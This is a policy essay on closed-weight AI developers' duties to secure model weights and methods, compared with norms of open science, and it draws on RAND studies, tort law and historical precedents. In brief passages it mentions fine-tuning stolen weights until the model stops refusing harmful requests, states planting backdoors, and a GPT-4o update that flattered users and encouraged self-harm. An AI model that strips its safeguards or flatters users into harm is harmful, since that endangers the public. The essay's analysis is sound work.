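# Security and information-protection duties of closed-weight AI developers compared with open research

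## What closed and open developers hold, and what a duty to protect it could mean

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training. Closed-weight developers keep these numbers private and sell access to the model through their own or a partner's servers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their most capable models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so thieves, rival companies and foreign intelligence services have reason to want the private ones. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much care closed-weight developers owe the public in guarding them.

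Publishing a model gives it to everyone a thief might have sold it to, and leaves the developer with nothing to guard. The puzzle in this disagreement is that only a developer that withholds its model, perhaps out of caution, has a secret to protect and possibly a duty to protect it well.

### Why weights are costly to make and cheap to copy

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are mostly the multipliers. The architecture, a much shorter description, specifies the order of the operations. Training starts with random weights, has the model guess the next word over a huge body of text, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those guesses. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, but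 nobody can reliably recover the training text from them. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compare a trained model to a cake, from which no one can confidently work out all the ingredients and how it was baked.

Repeating those guesses and corrections takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Figures for a single training run can leave out most of the cost of developing a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier experiments, while analysts put the cost of its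 hardware at well over $500 million.

None of this cost recurs when someone copies the file. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The download fits on one consumer disk and takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a skilled person may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND puts the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, but that figure does not show the upfront cost. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on Dell's download hub pairs the model with a server built around NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips.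 A well-funded gang or a state agency can run such a model, but a criminal with a laptop cannot.

A closed-weight developer filters questions and answers on its own servers and can close abusive accounts. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that copies spread irreversibly. When testers found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading over three million times a month.

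Casper and colleagues discuss release, which means deliberate publication, but the same holds after a leak (accidental or unauthorised disclosure) or a theft (deliberate taking by an outsider or an insider). A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it requires only ordinary customer access.

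### Four things a developer may guard

Closed-weight developers let customers query their models but keep the weights on the company's servers. The weights are the most familiar thing to protect, but protecting them is difficult because a commercial model has to answer requests over the internet at all hours, so its owner cannot simply keep it offline.

Developers also hold weights that no customer can access, for models that are still in training or testing or that they have decided not to release. Open-weight developers do this too. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own servers and promised to release the weights later in July. Until it published them on 27 July, it was keeping a leading model's weights secret, as a closed-weight company would. Someone who stole them on 20 July would have had them a week early, and would have gained much more if Moonshot had then decided not to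 publish.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, techniques applied after the main training, and methods that make a finished model run faster or answer better. They exclude weights, raw datasets and common knowledge in the field. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. Stolen insights don't provide a working model, but a thief with chips, data and engineers can apply them to every later model he builds, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights as the capacity to build frontier AI rather than just use one instance of it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Insights are also spread across code,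 documents and people's memories, whereas weights are files that a company can keep in a few places and monitor.

The last item is user and business data, such as customers' conversations, contracts and payroll. Every online company holds such data. Privacy and confidentiality rules apply to it whether or not the company publishes its models, so it has little bearing on the dispute over weights.

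| | Holds in secret before release or launch | Still holds in secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight developer | Unreleased weights; insights | The same weights, now in service; insights; user data |
| Open-weight developer | Unreleased weights; insights | Some insights, often including how it chose its training data; user data if it also sells access |
| University or public group that publishes in full | Unreleased weights; insights until publication | Little beyond work in progress |

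The middle row is less open than the word "open" suggests. Open-source software comes with the source code used to build it, and the equivalent for a model would be its training data and training code. Nobel and colleagues noted that Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept the training data, so outsiders could adjust a Llama model but could not build its successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full account of training data that the formal definition of open source requires. Moonshot was fairly generous by this standard. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, it published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure along with K3's weights.

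Some developers, mostly outside the large companies, publish their models in full. In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists the non-profit institute Ai2 and the research group EleutherAI among those that publish weights, data and code together. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that did the same with a national model trained on public supercomputers. After such a release, the developer would hold almost nothing that a duty to protect could cover.

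### How a field that published came to withhold

Until the late 2010s, AI researchers in both companies and universities routinely published their methods. In June 2017 a Google team published the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The same month, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the method of training a model on human preferences that later made chatbots usable. Anyone could read about both for free, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use them as examples of very valuable insights.

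OpenAI broke with the custom on 14 February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code, and published only a much smaller version and a technical paper. It said it did so because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It also cited its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

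A staged release followed, in which a developer publishes increasingly large versions over several months and studies the effects of each. In May OpenAI published a version with 345 million weights and gave the two larger ones to selected partners. It justified the May step partly by arguing that many others could already train a model of that strength. This argument rests on marginal risk, the extra danger that a disclosure adds to what people can do without it, and recurs throughout the later debate. The model did not stay secret for long anyway. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling rebuilt GPT-2 in August, and OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, as *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from the time, reported.

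In November OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics of withholding can point out that nothing bad happened and that outsiders copied the model anyway. Defenders can reply that nine months is a short time, that the model was weak, and that OpenAI conceded it could not know of every threat. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda.

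By 2023 withholding had become indefinite, and its motives were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what the model can do over dozens of pages but omits its size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" and set no date for telling the public more. It planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of openness. Readers can't tell from the report how much was withheld for safety and how much for business reasons.

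In 2026, some AI companies have both open-weight and closed-weight models. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* recounts that Meta, which became known among developers for the open-weight Llama, launched its flagship Muse Spark as a closed model in April, then in August released the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer and promised to release Spark's too. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed flagship models and publish the weights of less capable ones. "Closed-weight" therefore describes a decision about a model more accurately than a kind of company, since a firm may hold secret weights for one product and none for another.

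That summer Washington considered restricting open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter opposing the idea. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places on one widely used ranking on 1 September, and open models held the next four. By mid-October the top eight were all closed, with open models a few months behind, as *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed from *MIT Technology Review*. The delay between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it is called the open-weight lag, and the value of guarding weights depends heavily on it.

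### What kind of duty, and a duty to do what

People can mean different things when they say that a company "must" protect its weights. One is a moral duty, which applies whatever the law requires. People usually justify it here by pointing to an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would suffer most of the harm, while the developer would have lost a trade secret. RAND likewise distinguishes the commercial reasons developers have always had to secure their models from the added public interest in preventing possible harm to national security.

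A legal duty exists where a statute, a regulator or a contract creates it and someone can enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a company's own public promise, which the company can usually rewrite. Most of what exists is voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. A company may obey every law and still wrong the people it exposes to harm, and a promise that others rely on may create a moral duty even if no court would enforce it.

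A duty could require a developer either to make a reasonable effort or to succeed. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, so a duty to succeed against such attackers would have been impossible to meet. Both sides can use RAND's scale of security levels, from SL1 (stops amateurs) to SL5 (plausibly stops the most capable states), to state how much protection they mean.

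Security is also different from secrecy. Security means protecting the weights by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, monitoring closely and running a programme against insider threats, meaning harm from employees, contractors and others with legitimate access. Secrecy means withholding information. A company can protect its weights well and still publish what its model can do, how it tested the model and where the model failed, or it can publish nothing and protect its weights poorly. The omissions in the GPT-4 report were secrecy, and they don't show how well OpenAI guarded the weights.

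The distinction is harder to maintain for insights, because an idea that fits into two sentences can leak in conversation, so protecting it partly means not talking about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which insights developers should share and which they should protect. Casper and colleagues want openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights, because outsiders need it to build a science of managing the risks. Most of that openness is compatible with a duty to secure weights, but not with a duty to secure everything a company knows.

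A developer that publishes its model's weights has nothing left to guard, and there are three competing views on what this means for the duty to protect models. On the first view, a developer that keeps powerful weights to itself takes on a duty to guard them, because it created the danger of theft and only it can prevent it. On the second, knowledge about AI should circulate like other scientific knowledge, and special duties to guard it would slow research and concentrate power in a few firms. On the third, duties should depend on what a model can do, so a dangerous model requires the same care whether its developer plans to sell access to it or give it away.

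The signatories of the July letter are close to the second position when they appeal to "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, moved towards the third position in the company's reply that month. He called harmless open-weight models a public good and asked for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

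## The case that keeping powerful weights creates a duty to guard them

Two arguments support the view that developers who keep powerful weights private must guard them for the public's sake. The custody argument is based on the danger of the weights, so it applies to anyone who holds them. The consistency argument applies only to companies that have made certain statements about their own models, because it relies on those statements.

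### The custody argument

People who hold this view seldom set it out in steps, but the steps are roughly these:

1. In the wrong hands, the model's weights could do serious harm to many people.
2. The developer created that risk by training the model, and profits from the model.
3. Only the developer can control who gets access to the weights.
4. Someone who creates a serious risk to others for their own benefit, and who alone can control it, owes those people protection in proportion to the risk, even if self-interest would recommend less.
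5. So the developer owes the public that protection.

RAND supports this argument without quite endorsing it. In its 2024 study, RAND argues that the public has its own interest in a company's security because stolen weights are so easy to abuse. It sees a problem in leaving security decisions to each company's security team "if an organization's responsibility extends beyond its own financial interests", since one team's unusual judgement could affect people far outside the company. RAND leaves open whether companies have that wider responsibility. When it published the study, it also said that its security benchmarks were guidelines and should not be treated as requirements.

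Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a far less cautious argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He predicted that American companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, within a few years. He argued that AGI's weights would be among the country's most important defence secrets, yet a rival could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one large file. He warned that terrorists or a rogue state could misuse a stolen model. China could use a stolen model capable of AI research to catch up, and in the race that followed neither the United States nor China would have time for safety precautions.

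Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not have gained China much, so in 2024 the claim that theft would cause serious harm was a forecast. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that it rested on assumptions about the speed of progress that needed more scrutiny. The claim has since become easier to defend. In April 2026 Anthropic said that one of its newest models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's statement in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and adds that the company judged its newest model too dangerous to release to the public. A company that believes such a description of its own model can hardly deny that theft would be dangerous, although the description is not independent evidence.

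*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI as a matter of national defence makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. The case for a duty to guard weights does not depend on that framing, because a criminal with a stolen model could injure people anywhere. Losing the American lead would harm one country, and people in other countries may not consider it a harm at all.

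Cloud companies and other partners may also hold copies of the weights, so the developer is not always the only one who can control access. Ramakrishnan cites a news report that company staff, with an armed escort, carried the weights of OpenAI's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, for use on a government supercomputer. After a handover like this, each holder controls its own copy, while the people a stolen model might harm control none. On the custody argument, each holder owes the public a duty to guard its copy.

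Aschenbrenner gives an example of how this care may go beyond what serves a company's own interests. If security measures slow a company's research by 10 per cent, it may fall behind its rivals, so it has a reason to skip them, although the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, adds that a foreign state could plant a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime without affecting the developer's peacetime profits. If commercial incentives turned out to be strong, the duty would still exist, but companies would meet it without much prompting.

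Aschenbrenner would extend the duty to algorithmic insights, which in 2024 he thought more urgent to protect than weights. He estimated that they could be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power, and complained that thousands of people had access to them with almost no background checks. He cites a precedent from 1940, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction and reluctantly agreed to keep the result secret after appeals from his colleague Leo Szilard. In early 1941 a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed it.

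The argument that developers have a duty to guard what they keep applies less strongly to insights than to weights, because an insight harms nobody until someone trains a model with it, and rivals may discover it themselves.

### The consistency argument

A company may refuse to publish a model's weights because terrorists or criminals would misuse them. A theft could put the same weights in the same hands, so the company's reason for staying closed is also a reason to prevent theft. If it guards the weights poorly, outsiders may suspect that it stayed closed to protect its sales and used safety as an excuse.

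Aschenbrenner made a closely related complaint about American AI companies. He wrote that they claimed to be building a technology that would decide national security, yet compared their own protection with that of "random tech startups", which he called "mental dissonance". His complaint depends on how important the companies said their technology was, rather than on their reason for not publishing it, which is the basis of the consistency argument.

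The argument therefore applies only to closed developers that give safety as their reason. It does not cover developers that publish their weights, because they have not said that strangers must not have them. A closed developer that says it is protecting its revenue can consistently buy only as much security as that revenue justifies. Many developers have mixed reasons, as OpenAI did when it cited both competition and safety for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Anthropic's decision to withhold a model as too dangerous is a much clearer case, because the company kept the public from using the model even through its own servers.

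To be consistent, a company needs enough security to stop the people it says it is worried about. Nevo found that the version of Google DeepMind's safety framework he examined fell short of this. DeepMind planned SL2 security for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By Nevo's account, SL2 would not stop organised cybercriminals or insiders, who are among the people most likely to pass such a model on.

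A company accused of inconsistency has some fair replies. It can reasonably refuse to publish a model yet accept some risk of theft, because a thief may keep the model to himself, while publication gives it to everyone at once. A company that is sincere about the danger may also have poor security because of haste or lack of skill.

The argument also has a more basic weakness. It shows only that a company's conduct doesn't match its words. The company can fix this by improving its security, but it can also withdraw the safety claim or publish the weights, neither of which makes anybody safer. Because the company can end the duty in these ways, the duty is weak unless customers or governments have relied on what the company said.

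### Strict liability for dangerous things

The custody argument resembles the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case that began when water from Mr Rylands' mill reservoir flooded Mr Fletcher's coal mine in Lancashire in 1860–61. In 1868 the House of Lords approved the rule that someone who collects and keeps on his land, for his own purposes, anything likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He is liable for the damage that naturally follows from an escape, even if he was careful. He can excuse himself if the victim was at fault, or perhaps if an act of God caused the escape.

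A developer that stores dangerous weights has also collected something harmful for its own purposes, and its neighbours bear a risk that they did not choose. But while water can escape by itself, someone has to take the weights, and someone then has to decide to do harm with them. In 1913 the Privy Council refused to apply the rule in *Rylands* where a malicious stranger had caused a flood from a reasonable domestic water supply. That ruling concerned an ordinary use of property, so a court might treat a highly dangerous model differently. The rule has also lost much of its importance in England. According to a textbook resource from Oxford University Press, some lawyers see little practical significance in it because negligence, nuisance and environmental statutes now cover much of the same ground.

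American courts have a similar doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and some writers want to apply it to AI. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes this for advanced models generally. An article in the magazine Noema compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, but acknowledges that a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would be much less of a deterrent.

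Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability. In one case he cites, which resembles the theft of weights, a North Carolina court held that possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make the owner automatically liable when someone takes it and commits a crime. He also warns that strict liability could encourage developers to publish risky models. A developer's servers may hold logs that connect a customer to an attack, but if the attacker downloaded the model, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law creates the same incentive, but under negligence the developer also has to worry that a court will find the release itself careless.

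### Negligence and the anthrax case

Negligence law holds people liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. The closest precedent for stolen weights is a lawsuit over the death of Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Boca Raton, Florida, and died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had posted to his workplace. His widow, Maureen, sued the US government and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation, claiming that the anthrax had come from their laboratories. She alleged that samples had been missing from the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick as early as 1992, and that Battelle had not checked the backgrounds of staff with access to the anthrax. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal.

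In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory handling exceptionally dangerous materials owes the public reasonable care to prevent others from taking and spreading them. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had referred the question to it. The court reasoned that the defendants had chosen to work with such a substance, that the duty grows with the risk, and that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves.

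This reasoning matches most of the custody argument, except that the court did not rely on profit. One of the laboratories belonged to the Army, so the duty cannot depend on making money. The court decided only that a duty existed. Maureen Stevens still had to prove that the defendants had been careless and that their carelessness had caused her husband's death.

Ramakrishnan applies the same principle to weights. He imagines an insider who steals a poorly protected model from its developer and uses it to kill many people. Negligence law would help the victims' families, but the law on defective products would not, because the developer never sold or distributed the model. Courts sometimes excuse a careless party when a criminal's actions led to the injury, but Ramakrishnan finds that they often decline to do so when someone steals a dangerous object and severe harm was highly foreseeable.

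Weights are further removed from injury than anthrax is, because somebody has to run the model, plan a crime with its help and carry it out. But in *Herndon v. Shands Teaching Hospital and Clinics, Inc*, a later Florida case, the majority applied the anthrax decision to drugs from a hospital. One judge objected that anthrax can kill on contact, whereas the drugs were harmful only if someone injected them. Weights are more like the drugs in this respect. Even the anthrax reached Robert Stevens only because a criminal posted it.

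Negligence law also covers some harms better than others. Ramakrishnan notes that courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so people who lose their savings to a criminal with a stolen model might have no claim. Probably nobody would have a claim for the loss of America's lead over China, which worried Aschenbrenner most.

### Rules for laboratories

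Regulators impose duties on laboratories before anyone is injured. US federal rules cover "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax. Laboratories that hold them must register, put staff through a government background check, restrict access, keep inventories and report any theft or loss. The rules apply whatever the laboratory's purpose and are stricter for the most dangerous agents. A similar system for weights would follow naturally from the custody argument.

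The comparison is weaker for detecting theft. A laboratory can count its vials, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so a company may never find out. The difference is not absolute, since a thief can take a trace of bacteria and grow more. Still, if Maureen Stevens was right about the missing samples at Fort Detrick, they were a warning that an AI company might not get. Since inventories would be of little use, the company would have to monitor who opens the files and how much data leaves its network.

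Regulators would also struggle to decide which models belong on the list. They know which pathogens are dangerous, but in 2024 RAND described assessing whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society as a "nascent field".

The comparison fails most clearly over publication, because a developer that publishes its weights has nothing left to guard, while a laboratory cannot end its duties by giving anthrax to anyone who asks. If the weights are as dangerous as the custody argument requires, publishing them would be a worse breach of the duty than letting someone steal them. The custody argument is therefore hard to confine to closed developers, unlike the consistency argument, which depends on what a company has said.

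### Blaming the victim of a theft

The duty to guard weights exists to protect other people, so a company that neglects it can be blamed even though the company is also a victim of the theft. People do not usually blame a householder for a burglary, and the same reasoning applies to the company's own losses. But neighbours would blame a householder who left a loaded gun on the doorstep, without excusing the thief. American law takes a similar view. Under a general principle that Ramakrishnan cites, a crime does not free a careless person from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A company that took reasonable care and lost its weights anyway would have met its duty.

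A practical version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies that expect blame may prefer not to look for evidence against themselves. Ramakrishnan describes this problem for AI risks in general, since a company's records of its own safety tests can help injured people's lawyers show that it knew of a danger. The problem could be especially serious for weights, because a company that does not look for intruders may never learn that anyone copied the files. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough, and he wants government institutions or independent experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

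### Whether a company can owe protection against a state

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and Aschenbrenner himself thought security against the most capable states would be "only possible with government help". He reported a security expert's estimate that, even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The measures he thought necessary include data centres with no outside connection, guards on the scale of a military base, security clearances and limits on employees' freedom to leave. Unlike companies, governments can threaten leakers with prison and draw on the experience of their intelligence agencies.

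*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, likewise concludes that states pose threats that no single company can address. It calls for public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of its authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the firm's market.

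These points rule out a duty to keep out the most capable states, but developers still have a duty to take reasonable care, because most thieves are much weaker. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* rates defence against ordinary cybercriminals as difficult but not extraordinarily so, and defence against states as extremely difficult. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a company's level of security matters even if the best state hackers could still get in. States also do not put their full effort into every target. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced that AGI was important, so American companies only had to stay ahead of the espionage that China was actually attempting.

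A defender of the custody argument can add that the developer chose to train the model, and that a developer who can't keep a dangerous model secure can often delay training it. Aschenbrenner foresaw this choice for a company close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but years away from adequate security. The company could press on and in effect hand the technology to China, or wait for better security and risk losing its lead. Since it can wait, the duty is demanding but possible to meet. But waiting protects nobody if a less careful rival trains an equally dangerous model.

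Nevo proposes that the US government and industry build highly secure data centres, which the government would own, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Companies or government agencies could move a model there for much stronger protection once its abilities justified the expense. The government would then partly control access to the weights and, on the custody argument, would share the duty to guard them. The company would still owe the public a duty to protect the weights from criminals, insiders and ordinary espionage, and it would have to tell the government which attackers it could not stop.

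## The case from openness and the norms of science against such duties

People who value openness worry that a duty to guard weights would spread, even if it at first covered only a few large files. A government that can order a company to secure its weights might next require it to keep its methods secret, and then restrict university researchers who publish similar ones. Aschenbrenner's essay gives them some reason to worry, since he thought insights needed protection even more urgently than weights.

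Most writers whose arguments support this position were addressing other disputes, such as Cold War controls on research or a possible ban on open-weight models. Their arguments may support publication without excusing a company that keeps its weights private and guards them poorly.

### Science as common property

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of why scientists share their work. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes a norm he called "communism", the common ownership of findings. A discoverer may have a law named after her, but she has no right to decide who uses it. She keeps only the recognition, which she can get only by publishing. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself, perhaps out of modesty. Merton thought this modesty misplaced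 and quoted Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social".

The norm also has a practical purpose. Merton saw the goal of science as extending certified knowledge, and researchers certify a result by letting their rivals check it. He thought this scrutiny, more than any unusual honesty, explained why scientists committed so little fraud.

Researchers can no longer check much of the most advanced work in AI. Outsiders could measure what GPT-4 did, for example, but OpenAI disclosed too little for them to repeat the work or find out which choices produced the result. Closed developers have also benefited a good deal from published research. They build their language models on the transformer, which Google published, and they now contribute much less to public research than they took from it.

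But Merton's norm covers findings, and weights may be more like an instrument. An astronomer owes her colleagues her observations and methods, but not her telescope. The comparison is imperfect, because a copy of the weights costs almost nothing and because other scientists often need the model itself to check a claim about it. Still, the norm applies much more clearly to methods and results than to weights.

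Merton also knew that industry followed other rules. He called the norm incompatible with treating technology as private property, and quoted an American court's 1897 statement that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". Some scientists, including Einstein, patented their work to keep it available. A closed developer relies on the inventor's right to withhold knowledge. By Merton's standard, it is wrong to keep the secret at all, but poor security does not correct that. A thief who copies the weights for his own use adds nothing to common knowledge and has even stronger reasons than the company to stay quiet.

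### When physicists stopped publishing

Scientists have sometimes suspended the norm of openness themselves. German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and early the next year Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold results relevant to a chain reaction. This first attempt failed within months because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined to wait and published its measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. Szilard later persuaded Fermi to withhold his results on graphite.

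In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee under the US National Research Council, and American journal editors sent it papers on fission before printing them. Louis Turner of Princeton had written a paper that pointed towards the use of what we now call plutonium. *Physical Review* received it in May 1940 and printed it in 1946 with the original date, so Turner kept his claim to have been first. Because the scheme delayed recognition without taking it away, ambitious scientists probably found it easier to accept.

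This precedent counts against an unlimited freedom to publish. The physicists who ran the scheme believed in open science and had no commercial secret to protect. They withheld results before the United States entered the war because they expected the research to lead to a weapon. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone kill thousands of people can't dismiss their example as government interference in science.

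The nuclear physicists' silence about fission would be much harder to repeat in AI. Nuclear physics in 1940 was a small field whose leading members knew one another, while AI researchers work in large numbers for rival companies and rival states. The physicists' silence was also a clue to what they were doing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

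### The American presumption in favour of publication

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson reported in 1982 that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviets, but that little of it had come from universities or open publication.

President Reagan set federal policy on restricting fundamental research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the funding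 agency must classify the research, and it must consider whether to do so before awarding the money.

Reagan's rule appeals to researchers because it leaves little room for a vague middle category. The government has to identify the secrets, and researchers can publish the rest. A general duty to protect "sensitive" AI knowledge would make researchers guess what it covered, and the cautious ones would withhold more than necessary.

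The directive's protection is incomplete because it allows other restrictions where a statute provides for them. A critic writing in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* also identified a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum that could still let officials control research. More recent governments have kept the directive but added conditions. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, an article for university lawyers, describes new rules on foreign funding, security training and Chinese partners. AIP's science-policy newsletter *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* reports that the White House published a strategy that month tightening restrictions on passing know-how to China in AI and several other fields.

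Closed-weight developers gain almost nothing from the directive. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. American export controls make a similar distinction. According to Mondaq, the controls on goods with both civil and military uses do not apply to technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. Researchers generally lose this exemption if they accept proprietary or security restrictions on the work.

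The freedom therefore belongs only to people who share their results. A university group that trained a model with federal money and meant to publish it could make a fairly strong appeal to this tradition, but a company that keeps its model secret to sell access to it does not meet that condition.

### Which part of a cipher the weights resemble

Engineers also object that secrecy often fails. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. An army has to teach its cipher to many people and carry the equipment into battle, so the enemy will eventually capture it. If the key is the only secret, the army can change the key and keep using the system.

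Publishing a design also lets experts look for flaws before an enemy can exploit them. The US government chose AES, the cipher that now protects much of the world's internet traffic, through a public competition in which cryptographers tried to break one another's entries. Programmers make a similar argument for open-source software, and critics of closed AI have adopted it. They argue that a company that relies on secrecy will miss flaws that outsiders would have found, and will have no defence once the secret gets out.

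Kerckhoffs wanted the key kept secret, however, because a cipher that follows his principle still fails completely if the enemy gets the key. His principle helps a closed developer's critics only if weights are more like a cipher's design than its key.

Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure even if a thief knows its design. Several things an AI company holds are like that design. One is the model's architecture, which RAND thinks is hard to keep secret anyway. Another is how the company protects its weights, including its encryption, who has to approve access, and how it watches for large transfers. Since these protections should work even against a thief who has read about them, the company can let outside experts examine them, and might have to if it wants anyone to believe that they work.

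Model weights belong with the key, because anyone who obtains them has what the system was meant to protect. Strictly speaking, they are closer to the message, since they are the thing worth stealing and the keys are the credentials that unlock them, but they need secrecy either way. They are also harder to replace than a key. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that the correspondents should be able to change the key whenever they liked, which limits the damage when they lose one. A developer can train a new model after a theft, at great expense, but the stolen copy will still work. If Kerckhoffs's principle has a lesson for weights, it is that they need more care than an ordinary key.

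### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

AI researchers borrowed arguments from computer security during the debate over GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news. The team published the code immediately and the weights of the larger versions some months later. It reasoned that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that security through obscurity was ineffective.

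Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these lessons carry over. They compare how much a disclosure adds to attackers' abilities with how much it adds to defenders'. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, gain the most. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the disclosure and it draws more people into finding a remedy. But an effective remedy must exist, and the people at risk must be able to adopt it at a reasonable cost.

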